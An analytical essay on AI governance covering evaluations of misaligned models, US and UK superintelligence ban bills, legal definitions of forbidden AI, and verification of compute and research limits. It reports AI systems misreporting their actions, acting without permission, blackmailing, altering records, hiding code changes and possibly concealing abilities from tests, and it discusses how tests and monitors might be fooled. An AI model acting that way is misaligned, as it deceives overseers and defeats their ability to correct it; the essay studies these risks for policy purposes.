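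OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, despite strong commercial reasons to release it, after its own tests showed that the model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as a normal part of business. The case shows that tests can catch faults a model doesn't conceal, but not how many concealed faults they miss.

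Companies also learn from cautious use. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some of its staff a model built for long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so the company withdrew it, wrote new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and restored limited access. This is the trial and error that Ball recommends, and it worked because the company could still withdraw the model.

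No developer can test every situation, so a good test result is much more useful if good behaviour carries over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that it sometimes does. After they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misconduct fell almost to zero in a quite different test built around fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the score, but not the models' behaviour in separate audits. A good score is therefore weaker evidence when the developer has trained the model on cases like those in the test.

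Models can improve on existing tests and still have other faults. In July 2026, Anthropic reported substantial progress on its earlier tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail, but also described new cases of models altering records and hiding changes to code.

Outsiders can now check more of this work. METR's investigators examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, and in September Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to study Anthropic's own incidents, with access to staff and transcripts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish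 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors make it harder for a company to hide or misread a bad result. They can also examine records of training and everyday use, where an agent may have less reason to suspect a test. Those records matter because, The Decoder reports, METR thinks a full inquiry should cover which training produced the misconduct and whether the company's remedy addresses it. But an agent that can fool a company's tests may also fool an assessor's, and companies still decide how much access assessors get.

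### Which results would favour each side

Before release, a developer could publish how often it expected an agent to exceed its instructions, and outside assessors could compare that forecast with a year of real use. Repeated accurate forecasts for increasingly capable agents would support conduct rules. The case for type limits would be stronger if agents kept behaving much worse in real use than in tests, especially if the gap grew as they got better at recognising tests.

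Researchers could also train hidden long-term goals into some models and test whether assessors can find those goals without being told which models have them. If the assessors still succeeded as the models became more capable, perhaps by examining the models' internal workings as well as their behaviour, Cohen's claim about testing would be much weaker. The claim would gain support if assessors began to miss the goals, or if an agent passed every test and an inquiry later found that it had been waiting for a real opportunity.

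Future incidents will also be evidence of whether people can control advanced agents. If companies fixed their faulty setups and serious misconduct mostly disappeared, or if monitors reliably stopped it within seconds, the failures of 2026 would look like the early accidents of a new industry. It would be harder to argue that people could control stronger agents if agents kept breaking out of well-built environments, or if an attack ended only because the agents happened to stop.

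Even a good test record would leave open how much risk to accept. If assessors watch 10,000 independent runs and see no serious misconduct, they can be 95% confident that the true rate in similar situations is below about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only 5% (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A company that ran the agent a million times a day could still have about 300 incidents a day. That might be tolerable if each incident only deleted a few of someone's files. If a single incident could permanently remove people's ability to correct the agent, the assessors would need far stronger evidence than a count of good runs, such as an explanation of why the agent would not try to do this or could not succeed.

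## Can the law define a forbidden type of system?

A law that forbids a type of AI has to describe it clearly enough for a company to know, before building a system, whether the ban applies. Ball and Raus doubt that anyone can do this for superintelligence. Until 2026 they were arguing mostly against open letters and declarations, which courts don't enforce. Now there are two bills, one in Congress and one in the British Parliament, and people can check their wording against actual systems.

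### The American bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would permanently ban any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the second covers any system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

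The bill separately bans systems with traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" characteristics, and having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. According to Reason, they include automating AI research or greatly speeding it up, and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

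Finally, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which according to Stan means systems trained using 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing anything to the public.

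An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. The department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

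The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in early January 2027. Reason reports that Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, because the current bill uses the term once without defining it.

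### From "match" to "exceed"

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their main definition within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in a wide variety of fields or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their announcement on 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" and leaves out the part about easy modification.

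Suppose there are 100 kinds of mental work, and a model does at least as well as people at 80 of them but better at only 30. Only the first wording covers this model. The change therefore excludes much of what people usually call artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most human work about as well as humans do. It also excludes a system that beats people in a large minority of fields, even if those include hacking and persuasion, unless another part of the bill applies. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a model that its maker had kept just below the threshold, when a little more training would take it above.

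The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) opposed the first version in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He wanted an agency for AI and could accept a pause of several years, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. The new wording narrows the ban but keeps it permanent. After the sponsors released the new version, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same dangers, praised them for acting but called for "a more measured approach".

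Whose performance the system has to exceed may matter more than the choice of verb. A model might beat the average adult at 85 of 100 kinds of work, but beat the leading expert in each field at only 20. That model is a superintelligence if "human" means an ordinary person, but far from one if "human" means an expert. A lawyer could also argue about how to count domains. Mathematics might be one domain or a dozen, and a model that is much better at mathematics than at anything else could be legal under one count and illegal under the other.

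The list of precursors makes all of this less important, because it covers far more than the main definition. Any good chatbot can write a convincing lie, so it arguably has the capacity to deceive humans. The sponsors say current models can hack into computers. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue over whether that help "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that can "automate" it, with no qualifier. The sponsors say current models can already do that. So a company whose model fell well short of superintelligence could still be committing a crime.

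Lawmakers can't rely on the word "superintelligence" to make the definition clearer. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most new documents. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order's definition of the term includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition would cover a spam filter. The order doesn't change existing statutes, but in it Trump asks officials to propose a new definition for Congress to adopt.

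### The British bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had proposed a kill switch for data centres, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, drafted it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition, which covers an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities".

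This definition doesn't compare the system with human intelligence. A model that could prove any theorem but couldn't resist the authorities would be legal in Britain and might well be illegal under the American bill. The British wording is closer to the idea of meaningful human control, because its test is whether a system could defeat the people whose job is to restrain it.

But something much less capable than a superintelligence could also meet it. Suppose a criminal gang had an AI that was good only at breaking into police dispatch computers. The AI could make an authority ineffective and seriously damage the country's security. There are good reasons to ban such a tool, but they are the reasons for banning a weapon, and the AI might do exactly what the gang told it to.

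The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and provide for monitoring and restricting precursors to superintelligence. It would also require the government to seek an international ban. Its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was set for Friday 13 November 2026. Backbenchers' bills share only a few hours of debate on a Friday, and a single MP can block a bill that the House doesn't reach in time by calling out "object".

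Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The government objected to a kill switch because people could still build the models elsewhere, and the same objection applies to a national ban. The bill tries to address this with a duty to seek an international agreement, but the ban would take effect in Britain even if no other country agreed.

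### What else a definition could measure

The main definitions in the two bills are based on capability (how well a system performs) and outcome (the disaster it could cause). A law could instead base its definition on how developers designed the system, how far ahead it plans, how much computing went into training it, or how long it acts by itself.

The "reckless architectures" clause in the Pro-Human AI Declaration is based on *design features*. It covers systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. An inspector can look for these features in a company's plans and code, but some ordinary software has them too. A video site's recommender may update itself every hour from what people watch, so in a sense it improves itself without anyone's approval. A drafter could exclude the recommender by covering only systems that redesign their own learning method, rather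 than just adjust their numbers, though an engineer might then move the redesign into a separate program.

*Planning horizon* is the measure that Cohen and colleagues prefer. For some systems it is possible to read it from the training code. Developers who use reinforcement learning often discount later rewards, multiplying the value of a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is less than 1, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth

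1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

and engineers treat this as a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99 the answer is 100 steps, and with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000. But a step might be one movement of a robot's arm or one month of running a company, so the law would have to set the limit in hours or years. A developer could also train a model only on short tasks and then tell it to keep working towards a goal for ten years. The training code would show a short horizon, and the long-term goal would be in the instructions.

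The American pause is based on *training compute*, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ operations, as the threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic" risk and its developer owes extra duties. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, so it can tell whether it will exceed the threshold. But training compute is a weak guide to what a model will do. Two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in ability, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. A model can also do better on hard problems if it has more computing when people use it, which a limit on training doesn't count.

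That last gap is one reason the computer scientist Takayuki Osogami proposed in 2025 that the law regulate agents by the *extent of their autonomous operation*, judged by the sequences of actions an agent takes by itself. A regulator could read these from the agent's records, without measuring how the agent had changed the world. A bill before the US Senate since 2025 uses a related idea. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would require companies to put advanced systems through a government testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day, and it defines superintelligence partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods.

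The length of a sequence is a poor guide to danger, though it is fairly easy to measure. A coding agent may take thousands of harmless steps to build a website, while an agent with access to a bank account can empty it in one step. Companies could also shorten the sequences on paper by paying someone to click "approve" every hundred steps, and that person would be like the operator with the light bulb. Many agents shared the work in the attack on Hugging Face, so a limit would have to apply to a group's combined actions.

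### Defining a ban by the catastrophe

In a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, the lawyer Katalina Hernández objected to proposals that define a forbidden AI as any that could lead to human extinction. She argued that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and that under such a definition the authorities would have nothing to act on until it was too late.

Suppose prosecutors suspect a company of training a system that could disempower humanity, but the system hasn't done anything yet. The prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was capable of this, and the company's engineers would testify that it wasn't. Only the disaster itself would be conclusive proof, because a system with a reason to hide its abilities might do so in tests.

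Hernández wanted legislators to forbid specific earlier steps instead, as arms control does. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, exporting countries apply their strictest controls to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. An engineer can calculate whether a missile meets that description without knowing whether anyone will fire it. She suggested similar thresholds for what an AI system can do, such as copy itself without help or acquire resources on a large scale.

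Supporters of the two bills can reply that both definitions concern what a system *could* do, so a system would be illegal before it hurt anyone. The law often punishes people for creating a risk. Drink-driving law shows why this reply is incomplete. English prosecutors don't have to prove that a driver was likely to crash, only that the driver had more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in every 100 millilitres of blood. That limit allows the law to be enforced before anyone is hurt, although some people who would have got home safely are convicted.

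A better reply is that an outcome clause is useful alongside such numbers. A driver can be under the alcohol limit and still be guilty of dangerous driving. Similarly, a company might design a system to stay just below every technical threshold while its staff privately discussed how easily the system could overpower its controls. An outcome clause would let prosecutors use those discussions as evidence.

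Severe penalties might also make a vague ban effective. If executives risked 20 years in prison, their lawyers would tell them to avoid anything the ban might cover. This would work best on companies that are already cautious, and it would discourage a good deal of harmless work. In the United States, courts can also strike down a criminal law as unconstitutional if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence would probably be challenged on those grounds, although the six listed traits make it more specific than that phrase alone.

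Hernández's argument is convincing against a ban that relies on outcome alone. It is weaker against the American bill, which also lists precursors and sets a compute threshold. The British bill provides for precursors too, and its enforceability would depend largely on how clearly they are defined.

### Five systems and nine definitions

The table applies these definitions to five systems. The chess program only plays chess. The coding agent works on software for hours at a time, and the chatbot only answers questions. The recommender adjusts itself according to what people watch. The superintelligence outperforms experts at nearly everything, pursues a goal for years, and could stop people from correcting it. For autonomous operation, the table uses an illustrative limit of 1,000 actions in a row without human approval.

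Using "wrongly" here assumes that a limit should forbid only the last of the five. People who think current coding agents are already too dangerous would count some of these errors as successes.

| Definition | Chess program | Coding agent of late 2026 | Frontier chatbot without tools | Self-updating recommender | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: "match or exceed" (first US summary) | Allowed | Probably wrongly forbidden | Probably wrongly forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
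| Capability: "exceeds" in most domains (US bill) | Allowed | Depends on whose performance counts | Depends on whose performance counts | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Outcome: could destroy or disempower humanity (US bill) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, if anyone can prove it |
| Outcome: could defeat the authorities (UK bill) | Allowed | Possibly wrongly forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, if anyone can prove it |
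| Any one precursor trait (US bill) | Allowed | Wrongly forbidden | Probably wrongly forbidden | Possibly wrongly forbidden | Forbidden |
| Designed to copy or improve itself, or resist shutdown (Pro-Human AI Declaration) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Possibly wrongly forbidden | Wrongly allowed, if nobody designed these abilities in |
| Long planning horizon and enough ability to escape control (Cohen and colleagues) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, if inspectors can find the goal |
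| 10²⁵ or more operations in training (US pause) | Allowed | Wrongly forbidden | Wrongly forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden, unless a new method needs less computing |
| More than 1,000 actions without approval | Wrongly forbidden if it plays 30 games in a row | Wrongly forbidden | Allowed | Wrongly forbidden | Forbidden, but only once it acts alone |

Only the American outcome clause and the proposal by Cohen and colleagues clearly classify the first four systems correctly. Both look good in the table largely because it specifies the abilities and aims of the fifth system, the superintelligence. To apply either one to a real system, an inspector would have to find out what the system was able or inclined to do. The compute threshold doesn't require this, and an inspector could apply it before training began, but it forbids the coding agent and the chatbot along with the superintelligence.

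Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ operations would help for a while by exempting many current models, but it would also allow any dangerous system trained with fewer. Legislators would have to keep changing any limit as methods improved.

The law could also combine several tests, and the result would depend heavily on whether it forbade systems that fail any of them or only those that fail all of them. Suppose each of three tests misses 10% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If failing any one test makes a system illegal, the law misses only 0.1% of dangerous systems (0.1³) but forbids about 49% of harmless ones (1 − 0.8³). If a system is illegal only when it fails all three, the law forbids under 1% of harmless systems (0.2³) but misses about 27% of dangerous ones (1 − 0.9³).

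The American bill mostly joins its criteria with "or", which is why so many current systems might violate it. Aguirre's definition joins its criteria with "and", so it covers only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. That excludes the chess program and the recommender. It also lets a company argue that its system is legal by showing that any one of the three properties isn't high enough.

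### A list or a licence

Legislators could state the purpose of the ban in the law, rather than settle every case there, and let a regulator keep a list of forbidden designs and abilities with measurable thresholds, much as officials add new drugs to the schedules of controlled substances. The regulator could correct an obvious mistake, such as the one about recommenders, without waiting for a new law.

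The list would often be out of date, though. Drug chemists used to escape Britain's list of banned drugs by slightly altering a molecule, so in 2016 Parliament forbade the supply of almost anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", and had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. A new kind of AI would be legal under a list until the regulator noticed it, but illegal under a broad ban with exemptions until the regulator had looked at it. The broad ban makes more sense if the damage from a first failure could be permanent, but it would be a heavy burden on small developers unless the exemptions covered most ordinary software.

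A broad definition would be easier to accept if the law required a licence instead of imposing a ban. If exceeding 10²⁵ operations were a crime, the companies behind the coding agent and the chatbot would have to stop. Under a licensing rule, they could continue after explaining their plans to a regulator and getting permission. Violations would also be much easier to prove, because prosecutors would only have to show that a company had trained a system above the threshold without a licence, not that the system could overthrow the government.

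The American bill already includes such a scheme in its charters. But as Reason describes the text, the ban on precursors applies to every person, so a charter might not protect a company whose model displayed one of the six traits. The sponsors' own summary seems milder, since according to Stan it describes self-modification as a warning sign. If the bill made all six traits warning signs that led the department to examine a system closely and possibly refuse permission, it would no longer make most leading models illegal at once.

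The drawback is that officials would make many of the decisions that the law had left open. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* objects to giving a Cabinet-level agency the power to decide which systems may proceed, on the grounds that politics would influence those decisions. An administration might refuse permission to a critic's company, or grant it to a friend's company that didn't qualify. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the first danger but do little about the second, since a company with an undeserved licence would have no reason to appeal.

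A regulator issuing licences would also have to judge whether people could control a system. If a company has to apply before training, so that approval comes early enough, the regulator can know only how much computing the company plans to use, how it will train the system and what it intends to use the system for. Nobody will yet know what the finished system can do. The regulator would therefore have to rely on the broad measures at first, then inspect the system repeatedly during training, with the power to stop the training if the company could no longer show that people could control the system.

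## Could compliance with a limit be verified?

Nobody can currently verify directly that a developer is complying with a limit on agents with long-term goals, such as the one Cohen and colleagues propose. An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see a model's goals. Tests of the model and reviews of its training code can both miss a long-term goal, and the owner could hand over the wrong code.

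Proposals for AI treaties involve checking what a developer needs to build a powerful system, mainly specialised chips, a great deal of computing power and skilled researchers. Chips are easy to count, but computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a system is.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a proposed treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so the treaty limits training compute.

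The United States and China would lead the coalition, because an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The rules for a new model would depend on how many operations its training takes:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
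| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the American bill, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility. The owner could still use them to run existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines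 that print them.

Inside the facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections than running one, so chips joined by slow cables could run models but not train large ones.

The draft also bans research that would improve the training of general-purpose AI, allow training outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

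If a government suspected a secret site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would probably treat a veto as a sign of guilt, but still wouldn't know what was at the site.

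A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain. The council could then require more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", including hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres, even in countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat might deter a small country, but between the United States and China it would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous.

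Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet want such an agreement, so they sketch a gradual route to it. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration and begin monitoring AI hardware. They would later tell each other where their data centres are and announce large training runs in advance, then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The ban would begin only after that. Many arms treaties came about this way, but companies would keep making chips and improving their models in the meantime.

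### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre would set much higher limits, of 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations per second when a system is running. The second limit is roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s.

He would rely more on the chips themselves. A chip could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission, and connect only to chips on an approved list. A regulator could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, since no signal travels faster than light. Phones already use similar security to lock themselves when stolen. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips could withstand a government determined to break it. They think better mechanisms could take two to five years to develop, and would use inspectors until then.

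### How large would a secret project have to be?

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, *N* chips reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in *d* days when

*N* × *d* ≈ 11,700.

Aguirre's limit takes 1,000 times as long to reach. The table's last column gives the draft's estimate of how easily governments could find a cluster of each size.

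| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | With difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | With great difficulty |

A cluster that governments might not find could therefore exceed the draft's limit in 12 days but would need 32 years to exceed Aguirre's. His limit is far easier to verify, though it allows much more powerful systems.

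The draft is also inconsistent about how soon governments would find small clusters. Its text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but according to its appendix, finding those with fewer than 100 would probably take up to two years.

Clusters much larger than 1,000 chips might also escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace most of the rest, but around a million would remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners. According to the paper, a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but a secret one can't be ruled out. Such a site could break even Aguirre's limit in four months.

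Electricity use would be one of the best clues to a secret data center. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so inspectors could look for power lines leading to a building with no obvious need for them. But some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply that much, so a government could generate the power secretly. Small sites would also be harder to detect this way, because 1,000 chips would need only 1.3 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes.

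### A fixed limit gets weaker

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of *r* each year, a system that needs *C* operations today will need *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years.

Suppose that building a dangerous system currently takes 10²⁶ operations, which 10,000 H100s could perform in 117 days. Governments would probably find a cluster of that size. But if the number of operations needed falls threefold a year, as the draft assumes, then after about six years 16 chips could do the same job in the same time, and the developer would not have to declare them.

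Most recent estimates give a faster rate of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, 16 chips would be enough in under three years. Across Epoch AI's 80% range, it could take from about 20 months to nine years.

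MIRI's own *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the draft agreement, estimates that algorithmic progress was faster than the agreement assumes, at 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and projects about twentyfold over the next year. The draft's figure came from data that ended in 2023 and covered only the first phase of training. The newer estimate includes later phases, which have become much more important. But it measures how quickly developers match a level of capability that someone has already reached, which may be easier than reaching a new one.

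These rates come from an industry that is free to experiment and spends billions of dollars doing so. A research ban would presumably slow progress. Small, secret projects might also benefit less than average from past discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains came from two changes that help more as training gets larger. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For very small training runs, the gains over a decade may have been only about twentyfold.

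This is encouraging for a limit, because a project that has to stay small would miss much of the benefit. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and Epoch AI notes that the paper extrapolates the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data. A developer can get such data for a small model from the answers of a larger one, and many large models would stay in use under the agreement.

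Regulators could lower the limit as methods improve, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. This largely supports Ball's warning that a limit becomes more intrusive the longer it lasts. A limit on computing alone might therefore work for only a few years, which is why the draft restricts research as well.

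### Can anyone check a ban on research?

A researcher can have an idea without any equipment and often test it with very little. The draft's lead author returned to this problem in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), which cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half of the new methods behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100s. The draft would let anyone own twice that many without declaring them.

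Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. Eight concern secret projects and include interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve concern organisations known to have the necessary skills and include placing auditors in their offices. Five monitor what declared chips are doing, and three aim to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary spying would work best against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model, since it pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known organisations, AI software would scan the code and the work of the organisation's models for forbidden research, and would call in a person only if it found something.

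Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need far more chips to make full use of it. If most large clusters were under inspection, the team would have to reveal its method to inspectors or do without those clusters. Industry researchers say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so the team might also need large clusters to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

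There are other reasons for optimism. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, and most of them would probably obey the law. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

The hardest problem is secret data centres, and it becomes harder once AI can do the research. If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 500 people has about a 99% chance of being exposed that year. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people are left, the chance falls to 18%.

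When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That may already be changing. By September 2026, Amodei was arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Scher remains unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban, and warns that governments could use some verification methods for political repression.

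### More computing when a model is in use

A limit on training doesn't stop a developer from making a finished model more capable by running it for longer on each problem or by running many copies. This is also getting cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed level of performance on a hard science test by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

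Inspectors could monitor large clusters after training ends, but Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. Slow cables between chips don't solve this problem, because a model can use the same cables for harmless tasks, such as planning a holiday, and dangerous ones, such as designing its successor.

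Aguirre's limit on operations per second is meant to fill this gap by restricting how fast a very large system could run, without requiring anyone to read its reasoning. But inspectors would have to decide what counts as one system. If a thousand agents share a message board, as OpenAI's did, each could stay far below the limit while the group exceeded it. Aguirre would count all the computing that contributed to an output, including computing done by other models, but tracing that across several companies could be very difficult.

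### Training spread over many sites

A developer who wants to avoid attention could replace one site of 100,000 chips with 20 sites of 5,000. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that new training methods make such arrangements easier because they need much less communication between chips. Spreading out the chips makes training harder to detect and also harder to stop, especially if volunteers around the world contribute them and nobody is in charge.

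A company could avoid a reporting threshold by renting chips from several cloud providers and keeping its use of each below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. The providers could catch it by pooling their records and checking who their customers really are, much as banks do.

Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on chips spread across different continents. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training one this way would be slower and harder. Still, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

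The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so splitting a forbidden training run among 63 garages with 16 chips each would still be illegal. But inspectors would have to discover that the garages were connected. To prevent such runs, the draft would limit the memory of undeclared clusters and ban research into scattered training, but some of the methods are already public. Kryś and colleagues point out that export controls would remain useful, because even a scattered project needs chips.

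### Secret state programmes

A government has far more ways to hide a project than a company does. It can build on a military base, generate its own power and imprison anyone who discloses the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that inspections, satellite images and suppliers' records could reveal many undeclared sites, but that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect.

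*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme case, a training centre on the seabed with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. It concludes that a country could build one, but only under demanding conditions. Other countries would be most likely to notice it during construction. Afterwards, they could listen for it with underwater microphones and watch for maintenance ships. A mine would be a more practical hiding place because technicians could reach the chips and the builders could pass the digging off as ordinary mining.

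The best reply is that a secret programme has to avoid every method of detection at once. It needs chips that nobody misses, power use that nobody notices and staff who never talk. But the methods may share weaknesses, as with Ball's layered defences against pandemics, and a competent government would look for them. The reply is stronger if inspections begin before governments build secret facilities. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist yet.

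### Chemical and biological weapons

States have banned both chemical and biological weapons, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare their stocks, factories and certain dangerous chemicals, and an international organisation inspects what they declare. States declared 97 production facilities, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks under inspection.

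The treaty has worked less well against hidden weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stocks it declared, but UN investigators found that its government used sarin, a nerve gas, in 2017. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that none ever has.

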